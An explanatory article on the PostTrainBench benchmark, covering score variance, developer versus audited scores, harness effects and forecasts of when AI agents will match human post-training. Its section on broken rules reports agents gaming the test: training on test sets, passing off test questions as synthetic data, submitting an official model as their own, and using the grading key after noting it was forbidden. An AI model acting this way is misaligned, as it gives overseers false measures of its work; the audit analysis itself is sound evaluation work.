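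Success on function calling was far from universal, though. The models trained by Opus 4.7 averaged 76.9% on BFCL, while those trained by the newer Opus 4.8 averaged 47.1% and those trained by Kimi K3 only 9.7%. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 1.50%, exactly the untrained models' average, which is what an agent would get if all its runs were flagged or failed to produce a working model. Results this poor reduced an agent's combined score by several points. If Kimi K3 had matched the official models on BFCL, its combined score would have been 37.6%, ahead of Sol.

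### Time, reasoning effort and model size

Agents made a sizeable part of their gains early. In Rank and colleagues' time experiments, they reached an average of about 10% to 12% with one hour, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. For Opus 4.5, which finished at 17.1%, the first hour accounted for between a quarter and a half of the total gain.

Many agents left much of their time unused. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours. Among agents in the same harness, those that worked longer tended to score higher, which suggests that stopping early lowered their scores. The correlation does not prove this, since better models may work longer because they find more worth trying.

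In April the team began to test the idea more directly, with "reprompted" entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Rank and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website that a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped before the ten hours were up. The person gave no technical advice, but because the agent had some human help, a reprompted score above the human baseline would be weaker evidence of autonomy than an ordinary score above it.

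Extra time also helps only if the agent uses it to try something better. Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more versions of its training program for a typical task, while GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. Both mostly adjusted their data and settings and stayed with supervised fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 added reinforcement learning in 33% of tasks, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Its combined score was still lower, at 16.4%, though it led on HumanEval, one of the tests where it used reinforcement learning.

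Raising the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes out before it acts, did not always improve scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 15.5% at low effort, 19.7% at medium and 17.2% at high. High effort used about 1.9 million tokens per run, nearly twice as many as medium. Rank and colleagues believe that the harness had to condense the longer record more often, so the agent lost useful information.

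High effort instead raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score, from 13.8% at medium effort to 17.8%, and used 2.8 times as many tokens. The average run still lasted only 1 hour 39 minutes, up from 53 minutes. A single model can therefore have two published scores four points apart, and an earlier model's results do not predict which setting will score higher.

Among Anthropic's models run in Claude Code, the Opus models substantially outscored the smaller Sonnet models and the even smaller Haiku models. Opus 4.6 scored 23.2%, for example, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.4%. These models also differ in training, and the experiment could not separate the effects of size and training. The harness alone does not explain the scores, because Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in Claude Code and Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% in the same harness.

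### How much repeated runs differ

The same agent can get quite different results between attempts. Rank and colleagues reported the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically lie from their average, for the agents they tested three times. For the combined score, it ranged from 0.8 points for GPT-5.3 Codex at medium effort to 4.5 for Opus 4.5, and it was 1.8 for Opus 4.6.

Scores on single tests varied much more than the combined score. Opus 4.6's standard deviation was 17.8 points on BFCL and 19.3 on GSM8K. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on BFCL with a standard deviation of 50.8 points, as happens when some runs score around 90% and others receive the untrained model's score. The combined score is steadier because good and bad luck on different tests partly cancel out.

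This spread makes close rankings unreliable. The standard error of a three-attempt average, its typical error due to chance, is the standard deviation divided by √3. That is about 1.0 point for Opus 4.6 and 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was second in March. The gap between them was 1.6 points, with a standard error of √(1.0² + 0.6²), or about 1.2, so chance could easily have produced it. The 1.9-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in version 1.2 is similarly hard to interpret, unless the additional seeds have made those scores much more precise.

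The long-term rise is too large for chance to explain, but its starting point is uncertain because Sonnet 4.5's 9.9% comes from only one run on each pairing. Cost is the main obstacle to more repeats. A full set of 28 runs with Opus 4.6 cost about $600 to $750 in model charges and up to $840 for the processor, so three sets cost up to about $4,800.

Chance will matter most when agents come close to the human baseline. Suppose an agent's true average is two points below the baseline, and its results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points. A single set of runs would then reach the baseline about one time in six, and the average of three sets about one time in 24. If six such agents each had one set of runs, at least one would reach the baseline about 65% of the time, even though all six have true averages below it.

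## Why estimates of the remaining gap disagree

By the benchmark team's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 had closed about 89% of the gap to the official models by the end of September 2026. People who accept that calculation can still disagree about how much is left. Some rely on scores that AI developers measured themselves, which can be five points higher than the team's. Others doubt that the score gains reflect better training, or that reaching the baseline would show much about an agent's research ability.

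### Developers' scores and the team's scores

The benchmark's team gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a score of 32.0% in version 1.1, while Moonshot's release post reports 36.6% (Kimi, 2026). For GLM-5.3, the team reports 34.5% and the developer 39.8%. In both cases the lab-reported result, which the developer measured and published itself, makes the remaining gap look smaller.

Moonshot's table only partly supports the explanation that developers favour their own models. Moonshot took the scores of three older models from the official results and tested three others itself: its own Kimi K3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the benchmark's official implementation for Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, set each model to maximum reasoning effort and averaged three runs. Fable 5 came first with 41.4%, followed by Kimi K3 with 36.6% and Sol with 34.6%. In the benchmark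 team's results for version 1.1, Sol scored 36.2% and led Kimi K3 by 4.2 points.

Chance could easily explain the difference for Sol, but probably not the one for Kimi K3. If both of Kimi K3's scores were averages of three attempts, and individual attempts had a standard deviation of two points, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The actual difference is almost three times that standard error.

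Stricter auditing is a better explanation for the difference. Moonshot published its table shortly before version 1.1 came out and describes no check for rule-breaking. Function calling alone could account for the whole difference. Kimi K3's models averaged 9.7% on that test in the team's results. If they had averaged about 71% in Moonshot's runs and scored the same on everything else, the combined score would have been 36.6%. Other agents have reached that level on function calling, so this explanation is plausible, but Moonshot reports only combined scores, which aren't enough to confirm it.

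Fable 5 scored 41.4%, well above anything the team had measured by July, but that score includes answers from Claude Opus 4.8, which responded whenever Fable 5 refused a request under its usage policy.

A figure of 49.3% for Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 would matter more, because it would leave only 1.8 points to the original baseline. Who measured it, and how, is unclear. It is also hard to reconcile with the team's 43.8% for the same model in version 1.2, which leaves out function calling. Adding a perfect function-calling score back in would give

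0.9254 × 43.8 + 0.0746 × 100 = 48.0%

At least 1.3 points would have to come from something else, such as looser audits, the old HumanEval scoring, a different harness or luck. Since we don't know who measured the figure or how, it is weak evidence that agents have almost reached the baseline.

### How much the harness contributes

The harness can change a score by more than a new generation of models does. The 12-point difference between GPT-5.1 Codex Max's scores in Codex CLI and OpenCode is an extreme case. Rank and colleagues found a smaller difference for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.1% in Google's harness and 14.9% in OpenCode, and almost none for Claude Opus 4.5, at 17.1% and 17.3%. The OpenCode scores come from single runs. Many of GPT-5.1 Codex Max's OpenCode runs may have failed outright or incurred a penalty, because its scores on AIME and function calling were identical to those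 of the untrained models.

A harness can also help by supplying knowledge the model lacks or fails to use. Yu and colleagues built AutoTrainess, which gives agents tools that encode human know-how about post-training, and it raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.21 to 26.94. Their starting score was three points above the 20.2% that Rank and colleagues reported for GPT-5.4 in March, so a different test setup may have moved the score almost as much as the tools did.

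Larger gains appear in Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*, a table on a site that collects published results. GLM-4.7, an older open model, had scored 7.5% in OpenCode, no better than the untrained models. The table lists it at 20% with only a new scaffold and at 31.91% with the ANDES method, according to that method's developers. It also lists Opus 4.6 at 23.16%, and at 28.52% with a context window of a million tokens, which holds a much longer record of the model's work.

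These figures need careful reading because Wizwand seems to average the tests differently. It gives the official models 44.81% rather than 51.1%, and ranks Opus 4.7 below the long-context version of Opus 4.6. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, Opus 4.7 entered in first place in April, a month after Rank and colleagues added the long-context entry. Comparisons within Wizwand's table still suggest that better harnesses could raise existing models' scores considerably.

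Whether such help counts as the agent's own work depends on what the forecast is for. A company that wants to automate post-training would give its agents the best tools available, just as it gives its engineers software libraries and internal guides. People write the agents' tools once, and agents can then use them on many models without further help. On this view, a score with AutoTrainess is a fair measure of what AI systems can do.

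The opposing view is based on the benchmark's purpose. Rank and colleagues withhold starter code to see whether an agent can work out an approach for itself. If people write the approach into the harness, part of the score reflects those people's skill. But every harness includes some human help. Even the standard setup includes an extra warning for Claude Code, which can start a training job in the background and then end the session before the job finishes.

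A reasonable dividing line is how specific the help is. Reminders to check the clock, save intermediate models and test a job on a small sample would be useful in almost any engineering project, and an agent that needs them is still doing the post-training. A harness that contains a tested recipe for each of the seven exams leaves the agent little to do but run it. Tools like those in AutoTrainess fall between the two. Testing them on exams their designers hadn't considered would show how much of the gain is general.

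Harnesses cannot make up for every weakness in a model. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* reports that changing the model within one harness changed the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 percentage points.

### Broken rules and wrong verdicts

Rule-breaking makes people doubt high scores, and audits of the March results uncovered several kinds. Rank and colleagues found that some agents had loaded a test's public dataset and trained on it directly. Others had copied test questions into data they described as synthetic, or had studied which questions their model got wrong and written training examples to match. Agents also used public datasets that contained problems derived from a test, possibly without noticing. In one run, Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B as its own work, with a note in the code explaining why.

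The commentary *To Train or To Game* argues that readers face an awkward choice between Opus 4.6, which had the highest score in March but 12 flagged runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no flagged runs but did not score far above untrained models given worked examples. The flagged runs cast less doubt on Opus 4.6's score than they seem to, because the penalty for them had already lowered it.

The remaining gap depends on how often the judge is wrong. If an agent has one run on each of the 28 pairings of base model and test, an honest run that closes the whole gap on its pairing adds about 43.6 / 28, or 1.6 points, to the combined score. The agent loses those 1.6 points if the judge wrongly flags that run. With three runs on each pairing, it loses about 0.5 points.

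A missed violation can do more damage, because a model that has memorised a test can score far above the official one. If one of the four base models learned all 30 AIME answers by heart, its score of 100% would add

0.2265 × (100 − 1.7) / 4 = 5.6 points

to the combined score of an agent with single runs, or 1.9 points if the violation occurred in one of three runs. On GPQA, the same failure would add 5.1 or 1.7 points. Opus 5.5 is an estimated 4.6 points below the baseline, so a few missed cases on the hardest tests could produce a false crossing.

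If any flags were false, they probably had the larger effect on Opus 4.6. If all eight of its HumanEval flags had been mistaken, and those runs had matched Claude Sonnet 4.6's average on the test, Opus 4.6 would have finished at about 25.3%. This is an upper estimate because Rank and colleagues describe clear violations in some of these runs.

The judge can flag runs wrongly because it treats unclear cases as violations, and it can easily miss test questions inside a large public dataset because it works from the agent's code. Its two verdicts also don't cover every violation. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used the key meant for grading to generate training data, hours after noting that this was against the rules. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the session record by then.

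Rank and colleagues also worry that better agents will break rules more often and hide it better, because their strongest agent had the most flags. The March results are weak evidence for this trend. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no violations, while MiniMax M2.5, which scored only 9.5%, trained on the complete GPQA test ten times. Using three judges in version 1.2 should reduce isolated mistakes but won't help with violations that all three are likely to miss.

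The official models did not go through the same audit either. Copies of older tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval are widespread on the web, and some may have been included in those models' training data. If so, the human baseline is also somewhat too high.

### Better answers or better formatting

Another disagreement is about what the gains consist of. Sceptics think agents mostly teach a model to put answers in the right format, which reveals skills it already had. Untrained models reach 18.1% when given worked examples, which supports this view, and the results for the four base models show where the argument is strongest.

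| Base model with worked examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.0% | 29.9% | 74.4% | 67.7% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.3% | 26.0% | 46.7% | 25.2% | 18.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 6.0% | 13.2% | 52.9% | 32.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 10.3% |

The test scores come from Rank and colleagues, and the last column applies the benchmark's weights to all seven tests. Without any training, Qwen3-4B already solves two thirds of the HumanEval problems, so an agent that trains it to 70% has added very little. Gemma-3-4B solves almost none, so the 37.3% that Opus 4.5 reached with it in the run described earlier looks more like a real improvement. This is uncertain, because worked examples may be a poor way to bring out what Gemma can do.

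Formatting could explain most of agents' improvement by March 2026, when the best score was 23.2%, but it explains less of the scores above 40%. Without function calling, the untrained models score about 8.0% under the standard rules and 19.4% with worked examples. Opus 5.5 scored 43.8%, so the examples account for 11.4 of its 35.8 points of improvement, or about a third.

Rank and colleagues attribute more of the improvement to formatting, which they expect to take agents to around 30%. If so, formatting would account for up to three fifths of Opus 5.5's improvement, leaving nearly 14 points to be explained by something else. However, their estimate includes function calling, where learning the format helps most.

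The results on individual tests support the same conclusion. In version 1.1, the best agents beat the worked-example scores on all seven tests, often by a wide margin. They scored 36.7% on creative writing, compared with 7.2% for worked examples, and 64.0% on HumanEval, compared with 31.5%. A model doesn't win more than a third of its creative writing comparisons just by following a template. But on AIME, where the answer is only a number, the best agent's models got roughly eight more answers right out of 120 than the untrained models did with examples. The sceptical view therefore still fits competition mathematics quite well.

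A broader version of the argument is harder to reject. Training can bring out much more than correct formatting, including the habit of working through a problem in steps, and it may do this without teaching the model anything new. Agents also train on public datasets, many of which contain answers written by stronger models, so they may be passing on the results of other people's post-training. But human teams use the same shortcuts, and a forecast of the crossing date depends only on when agents' scores match the human baseline.

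Any competent agent can gain points by fixing formatting, but only once. After that, it needs better data or better training methods to improve further, so the early rise from 10% to 30% is a poor guide to how long the last few points will take.

### What the benchmark misses in both directions

There is a good case that PostTrainBench understates what agents can do. The budget is small, agents tend to stop early, and the scoring averages several attempts where a company would keep the best one. The best of three normally distributed results is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Given Opus 4.6's spread on each test, keeping the best of three attempts for every pairing of base model and test would have raised its combined score from 23.2% to nearly 30%. This is a generous estimate, because part of the published spread may reflect differences between base models. Repeated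 attempts would still be cheap for an AI company, since a full set of runs with GPT-5.2 cost less than $35 in model charges, plus processor rental.

PostTrainBench may overstate agents' abilities because it lets them check each attempt against the target test. On a test with only 30 problems, two equally capable models can easily differ by five points, so an agent that picks the higher scorer may be picking the luckier one. The four base models are also small, so a mistake wastes hours at most. A team training a leading model has to predict from small experiments what will work at a much larger scale, and PostTrainBench does not test that skill.

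These objections are compatible because they apply to different uses of the score. The published results probably understate how far AI systems could raise a given test score with a realistic budget, but they overstate how much of a post-training team's job those systems could take over.

### What reaching the baseline would show

An agent could reach the baseline without being good at the methods behind today's leading models. Rank and colleagues found that agents in the March runs usually used supervised fine-tuning, with only one case of preference training. No agent trained a reward model, and the few that used reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program could check.

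*Agent^2 RL-Bench* is more demanding because agents have to build a complete reinforcement-learning pipeline, but such a pipeline gave the best final result on only one task. This suggests that an agent could match the official models on PostTrainBench while still struggling with reinforcement learning, a central part of modern post-training.

The evidence that agents are incapable of reinforcement learning is weaker than it first appears, because both benchmarks set tight limits on time and computing power. Supervised fine-tuning needs less of both and is more predictable, so a human engineer with ten hours might well choose it too. To show that agents can't do reinforcement learning, a benchmark would have to give them enough time and computing power for it to be the better option.

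Research also involves decisions that have no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Opus 4.8 had by then closed about 60% of the gap on PostTrainBench, so a model with a fairly high score there still failed to produce research that the original authors would accept.

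Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard to convince with a different approach. The study still suggests a plausible difference between the two kinds of work. On PostTrainBench, an agent can run the target test and see within minutes whether its last change helped, while in open-ended research it has to decide which experiment would settle the question and whether the results support the conclusion.

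Reaching the baseline would still have practical consequences. Citing the agents' wins at function calling, Rank and colleagues argue that even partial automation could speed up AI development in areas with a clear measure of success. A company could have agents tune hundreds of small models for particular jobs while its researchers decide which jobs are worth doing.

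## Extrapolating from past scores

The simplest way to estimate a crossing date is to draw a line through past scores and see when it reaches the human baseline. This direct method needs only scores and release dates. Indirect methods first forecast how capable AI models will be in general, then estimate what such models would score on the benchmark. The PostTrainBench dates in the examples are calculated from published scores, and nobody has issued them as forecasts.

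### A straight line through the records

In March 2026 the record stood at 23.2%, for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released on 5 February. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 9.9%. Rank and colleagues wrote that this pace implied the gap to the official models "may close faster than expected", but they gave no date. A straight line supplies one. Scores rose by 13.3 points in 129 days, or 4.24 months, which is

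13.3 / 4.24 = 3.14 points a month

Opus 4.6 was 27.9 points below the baseline of 51.1%. At the same pace, closing that gap takes

27.9 / 3.14 = 8.9 months

and the line crosses in early November 2026. Adding the 17.1% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in between moves the date by only a couple of days. Rounding matters more. Someone who counts September to February as five whole months gets 2.7 points a month and a crossing in late December.

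Later scores, which were not used to fit the line, can test it. The line predicts 34.7% for Claude Opus 4.8's release date in late May, and the benchmark's team measured 34.1% on the same version of the benchmark. By late July, the line predicted almost 41%, but the best score from the team's own runs was 36.2%, which the line had predicted for about six weeks earlier.

The autumn scores come from version 1.2, which leaves out function calling, so the comparison has to use shares of the gap between the untrained and the official models. The line predicted that 90% of this gap would be closed by late September, and Claude Opus 5.5 had closed an estimated 89% of it on the new version. A line through two points can't be expected to be this accurate over a year, and its summer error shows how far off it could have been at other times.

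Using only version 1.2 scores avoids mixing tests. That version's leaderboard lists 18.1% for a model from February 2026 and 43.8% for Opus 5.5. (Untrained models given worked examples also scored 18.1% on version 1, but this is a coincidence.) The low starting score is plausible, because removing function calling from Opus 4.6's March result leaves about 19.0%. Scores rose 25.7 points in seven and a half months, or 3.4 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 4.6 points to the estimated baseline of 48.4% would take six weeks, so this trend also reaches the baseline at the start of November. It would reach the old baseline of 51.1% in late November.

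Extrapolating from a shorter window gives an earlier date. Claude Opus 5 scored 35.7% on version 1.2 in July, and Opus 5.5 scored 8.1 points higher two months later, a gain of about 4 points a month. At that rate, agents would match the human baseline in late October. Rank and colleagues had expected progress to get harder above 30%. The September scores do not fit that expectation, although the summer of 2026 had looked like the start of such a slowdown.

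A forecaster also has to decide whether to fit the line to models in their makers' own harnesses or to the best system anyone has built. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 468* that Locus, a research system from the startup Intology, scored 44.7% with Opus 5, compared with 34.1% for Opus 5 without a special harness. According to Intology, the benchmark's team verified the result and checked it for contamination and cheating. At the March line's pace, that 10.6-point gap equals more than three months of progress. Starting from Locus's score in August and adding 3.14 points a month gives a crossing in mid-October. The series of best systems fits the definition of a crossing date better, if the resolution criteria accept outside harnesses. Clark guessed that a system would exceed 51.1% on version 1.1 before the end of 2026.

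An extrapolated line also rises every day, but the record changes only when somebody tests a new system. Anthropic released six Opus models between late November 2025 and late September 2026, about one every two months. At that rate, the next would arrive in late November, weeks after the version 1.2 line crosses the human baseline, and it would need to gain at least 4.6 points. Four steps from one Opus model to the next can be measured within a single version of the benchmark. The gains were 6.1, 4.3, 2.1 and 8.1 points, so two were large enough. Four steps are too few to give reliable odds, and another company's model could also reach the baseline. Testing adds further delay. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, and its score followed in March.

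### S-curves and the ceiling

A straight line eventually passes 100%, which no score can do. Forecasters therefore often fit an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and flattens as it approaches a ceiling:

score = c / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, c is the ceiling, b sets how fast the score rises and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Rearranging gives

ln(score / (c − score)) = a + bt

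so the left-hand side grows by the same amount each month. Once someone has chosen c, two scores are enough to find a and b.

If the ceiling is 60%, the left-hand side is −1.62 and −0.46 for the March scores of 9.9% and 23.2%, a rise of 0.27 a month. At the baseline of 51.1%, it is 1.75. Rising from −0.46 to 1.75 at that rate takes 8.1 months from February, so the curve crosses the baseline in early October 2026. Other ceilings give very different crossing dates from the same two scores.

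| Assumed ceiling | Crossing of 51.1%, from the March scores | Crossing of 48.4%, from version 1.2 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Mid-July 2026 | Late October 2026 |
| 80% | Early August 2026 | End of October 2026 |
| 60% | Early October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| 2 points above the baseline | February 2027 | January 2027 |
| Half a point above the baseline | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| At the baseline | Never | Never |

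A curve whose ceiling is set at the human baseline approaches the baseline but never reaches it, so a forecaster who chooses that ceiling, perhaps because the official models seem like a natural limit, has assumed that agents will never cross the baseline. If the ceiling is slightly higher, the forecast date depends almost entirely on how much higher. Changing the ceiling from 60% to 100% moved the date by almost three months in March, but by only three weeks with the September scores, because less of the curve was left to guess.

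The ceiling is hard to estimate from scores until they get close to it. Extrapolating from the March scores, a curve with a 45% ceiling gives 34.7% for late May, the same as the straight line and within a percentage point of Opus 4.8's actual score. But the line crosses the human baseline in November, whereas the curve levels off below it. In May, nobody could have used the scores to choose between the two. Locus's 44.7% in August made a 45% ceiling hard to believe.

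Evidence from outside the curve can narrow the choice of ceiling. Combining the official models' scores on six tests with the 94.4% that GPT-5.6 Sol's models averaged on function calling gives about 51.8%. Since all of those scores have already been reached, a forecaster who sets the ceiling below 51.8% has to explain why agents could not match them in ten hours on one processor. A ceiling of 100% would require models of at most four billion parameters to solve every competition problem and win every comparison of creative writing.

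Clark describes a test that relaxes the time limit. On PostTrainBench+, Intology's variant of the benchmark, Locus scored 51.6% using more than 4,000 hours of H100 time, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 44.3% and the open model GLM-5.2 at 42.7%. Clark says this beats the human baseline. But Intology claims that its models surpassed the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, which is a comparison on one base model, while the 51.1% human baseline is an average across four. The result is better evidence that more computing power still raises scores than that ordinary runs can exceed 51.1%.

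### Few points, records and noise

The method is still unreliable when the ceiling is estimated from so few scores. An S-curve has three unknowns, so it can pass exactly through any three rising scores. Fitted to the scores of Sonnet 4.5 (9.9%), Opus 4.5 (17.1%) and Opus 4.6 (23.2%), the curve has a ceiling of about 26%. Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded that ceiling two months after Opus 4.6 came out, scoring 28.6%.

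That ceiling came from noise as much as from any slowdown. Opus 4.5's 17.1% was the average of three widely varying attempts, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the average had been 2.6 points lower, which could easily have happened by chance, the same fit would have put the ceiling at about 130%, an impossible score. The curve would then have had no effective limit, instead of predicting that agents would stall at half the baseline.

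Noise in the scores also widens the range of dates that a straight-line extrapolation gives. Suppose the typical error is two points for Sonnet 4.5, which had a single set of runs, and one point for Opus 4.6. The error in the difference between them is then √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points, which makes the error in the slope about 0.5 points a month. A range of two such errors on either side puts the slope between roughly 2.1 and 4.2 points a month, and the line crosses the human baseline between late August 2026 and mid-March 2027.

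This range extends more than four months after the central estimate but little more than two months before it, because the waiting time is the gap divided by the slope. Progress that is a third slower lengthens the wait by half, while progress that is a third faster shortens it by only a quarter. Forecasts from trends therefore usually have a longer tail on the late side, even before allowing for benchmarks that end or progress that stalls.

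By September, the same kind of noise mattered less. An error of about a point in Opus 5.5's score shifts the projected crossing date by about ten days if scores rise 3.4 points a month. The main uncertainties were by then the exact baseline, the date of the next strong release, and whether the trend would continue.

Keeping only record scores creates a different problem. A record reflects luck as well as skill, and more entries give more chances for a lucky score. If a leaderboard grew from five equally good agents to twenty, and each score had a typical error of two points, the expected record would rise by about 1.4 points even if the agents had not improved. This is less of a distortion for a question about the first crossing, since a lucky record may count. But the rise from adding entries slows as the leaderboard fills, and a line drawn through the early records would assume it continues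 at its early rate.

Record scores also don't show the uneven progress of individual companies. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, so a forecaster extrapolating only from OpenAI's models in March 2026 would have found no date when they would reach the human baseline. The company's models made large gains shortly afterward.

### Predicting general capability first

Few models have PostTrainBench scores, but dozens have results on mathematics, coding and general knowledge benchmarks. The indirect method uses these other results to estimate a single measure of general capability for each model. It forecasts that measure from release dates, then converts the forecast into a PostTrainBench score.

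*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for such forecasts. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it, with computing power adjusted so that small models trained on unusually large amounts of data can be compared with others. Two methods predict the benchmark score directly from one of these inputs with an S-curve. The other four use a straight line to predict an intermediate measure, then an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure.

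One intermediate measure was PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores. This is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, around 80% according to earlier research. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins, and by more when its opponent is strong.

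Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods by using each one to predict later results from earlier ones. They took 38 models from a public leaderboard covering six benchmarks, sorted them by release date and divided them into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted only errors on frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. The errors below are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

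| Starting point | Intermediate measure | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | PC-1 | 8.2 |
| Release date | Elo | 9.5 |
| Training compute | PC-1 | 10.5 |
| Training compute | None | 11.9 |
| Release date | None | 12.5 |
| Training compute | Elo | 19.7 |

Forecasting through a general measure cut the error of date-based forecasts by a quarter to a third. This supports the indirect method, but the errors are still large for predicting when agents will cross a baseline. An error of 8.2 points is larger than Opus 5.5's distance from either version of the PostTrainBench baseline, and equals more than two months of progress at the recent pace. Some of the test windows were only two months long, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

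Part of the advantage comes from having more data for the second step. Pimpale and colleagues used only frontier models to fit the line from date to capability, but used all models to fit the curve from capability to benchmark score, assuming that weak and strong models follow the same curve. The method can fail at the first step if general capability grows faster or slower than before, and at the second if the benchmark depends on a skill that the general measure doesn't capture.

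### What the method predicted for agents

Pimpale and colleagues then applied the Elo version to three benchmarks for agents: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems; Cybench, which tests cybersecurity; and RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. Elo had come second to PC-1 in the test, but almost every leading model had a public Elo rating. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they ran 17 models themselves in a simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. For RE-Bench, they used METR's scores for eight models.

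"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" makes separate forecasts for agents in simple harnesses and for agents in the best harnesses on public leaderboards. When it was written, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the paper's simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple harness | Forecast for January 2026, best harness | Target | Expected date, simple harness | Expected date, best harness |
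|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 | December 2026 | – |

The choice of harness moved the expected date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified by almost two years. This effect is much larger than that of Locus on a PostTrainBench forecast, partly because 90% is near the top of the S-curve, where gaining a few points takes a long time.

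Pimpale and colleagues calculated the ranges by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random samples from their data, allowing the same model to appear more than once in a sample, and refitted the curves each time. With the best harnesses, 95% of the resulting dates fell between October 2025 and September 2027 for SWE-bench Verified, between April 2026 and April 2029 for Cybench, and between August 2025 and May 2033 for RE-Bench. The RE-Bench range is so wide that its central date of December 2026 is not very informative. All the ranges had longer tails on the late side.

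Pimpale and colleagues chose the ceiling for their RE-Bench forecast in a sensible way. They averaged the benchmark makers' estimates of the best achievable score on each task, which gave 1.67. Scores on RE-Bench can exceed 1, the level of the reference solution, so a ceiling of 1 would have ruled out a crossing in advance. For the other two benchmarks they used 100%.

On SWE-bench Verified, that ceiling was doubtful. In February 2026, a month before the expected date for 90%, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If a model's correct solutions kept failing these tests, it could score only about 84% without memorized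 answers, below both the 87% forecast and the 90% target. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score might partly reflect memorization.

A forecaster could not have foreseen this from past scores. Anyone forecasting PostTrainBench scores should therefore read the test questions as well as the trend. PostTrainBench has already dropped one of its original seven tests.

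Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models whose progress came from larger training runs. They warned that models trained to reason at length before answering might improve faster than they had forecast. Apollo Research, where several of them worked, noted that some of the authors considered the estimates too conservative for this reason.

Forecasters who write scenarios also make this kind of prediction in passing. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, forecast that the successors to OpenAI's Operator agent would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Operator had scored 38%, and a typical skilled non-expert scored 70%. A later review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged the scenario's broader account of agents to be "panning out", since agents could make purchases on some shopping platforms but were not yet widely used. It also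 found that the scenario arguably undersold agents' role in software work. Those judgements are more open to dispute than the OSWorld forecast, which can be checked against the agents' scores.

### Applying a capability index to PostTrainBench

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, can replace PC-1 or Elo. Epoch AI gives Sonnet 4.5 an index of 146.9, Opus 4.5 149.6 and Opus 4.6 155.6. Across the fourteen models with both an index and a PostTrainBench score from March, a linear fit on the index explains about 84% of the variation in PostTrainBench scores.

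The first step is to project the index. OpenAI's best model went from 150.0 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 157.9 in March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro), a rate of almost 14 points a year. The second step is to find the index at which PostTrainBench scores reach 51.1%. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the fourteen models, reaches that score at an index of about 169, which OpenAI's best model would reach around the start of 2027 at the same rate. A straight line fits the same models about equally well but reaches 51.1% at an index of 182, which moves the forecast date to December 2027.

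The direct line from the same month crossed the human baseline in November 2026, and later models' scores supported it. For Opus 4.8, which has an index of 158.3, the S-curve predicts a PostTrainBench score of about 26%, but the model scored 34.1%. The curve was much more accurate for GPT-5.5, which has an index of 158.6. It predicts 27%, and the benchmark's team measured 27.2% on version 1.1. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on that version despite its slightly lower index, so it must have had some skill at the task that the index does not capture, perhaps persistence over a ten-hour session.

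The indirect methods did better over many benchmarks in the test by Pimpale and colleagues, and this single comparison doesn't overturn that result. But it suggests that the skill PostTrainBench measures has been growing faster than general capability, at least in Anthropic's models. If developers train agents on this kind of work, as some researchers have begun to do, a general index will continue to lag behind.

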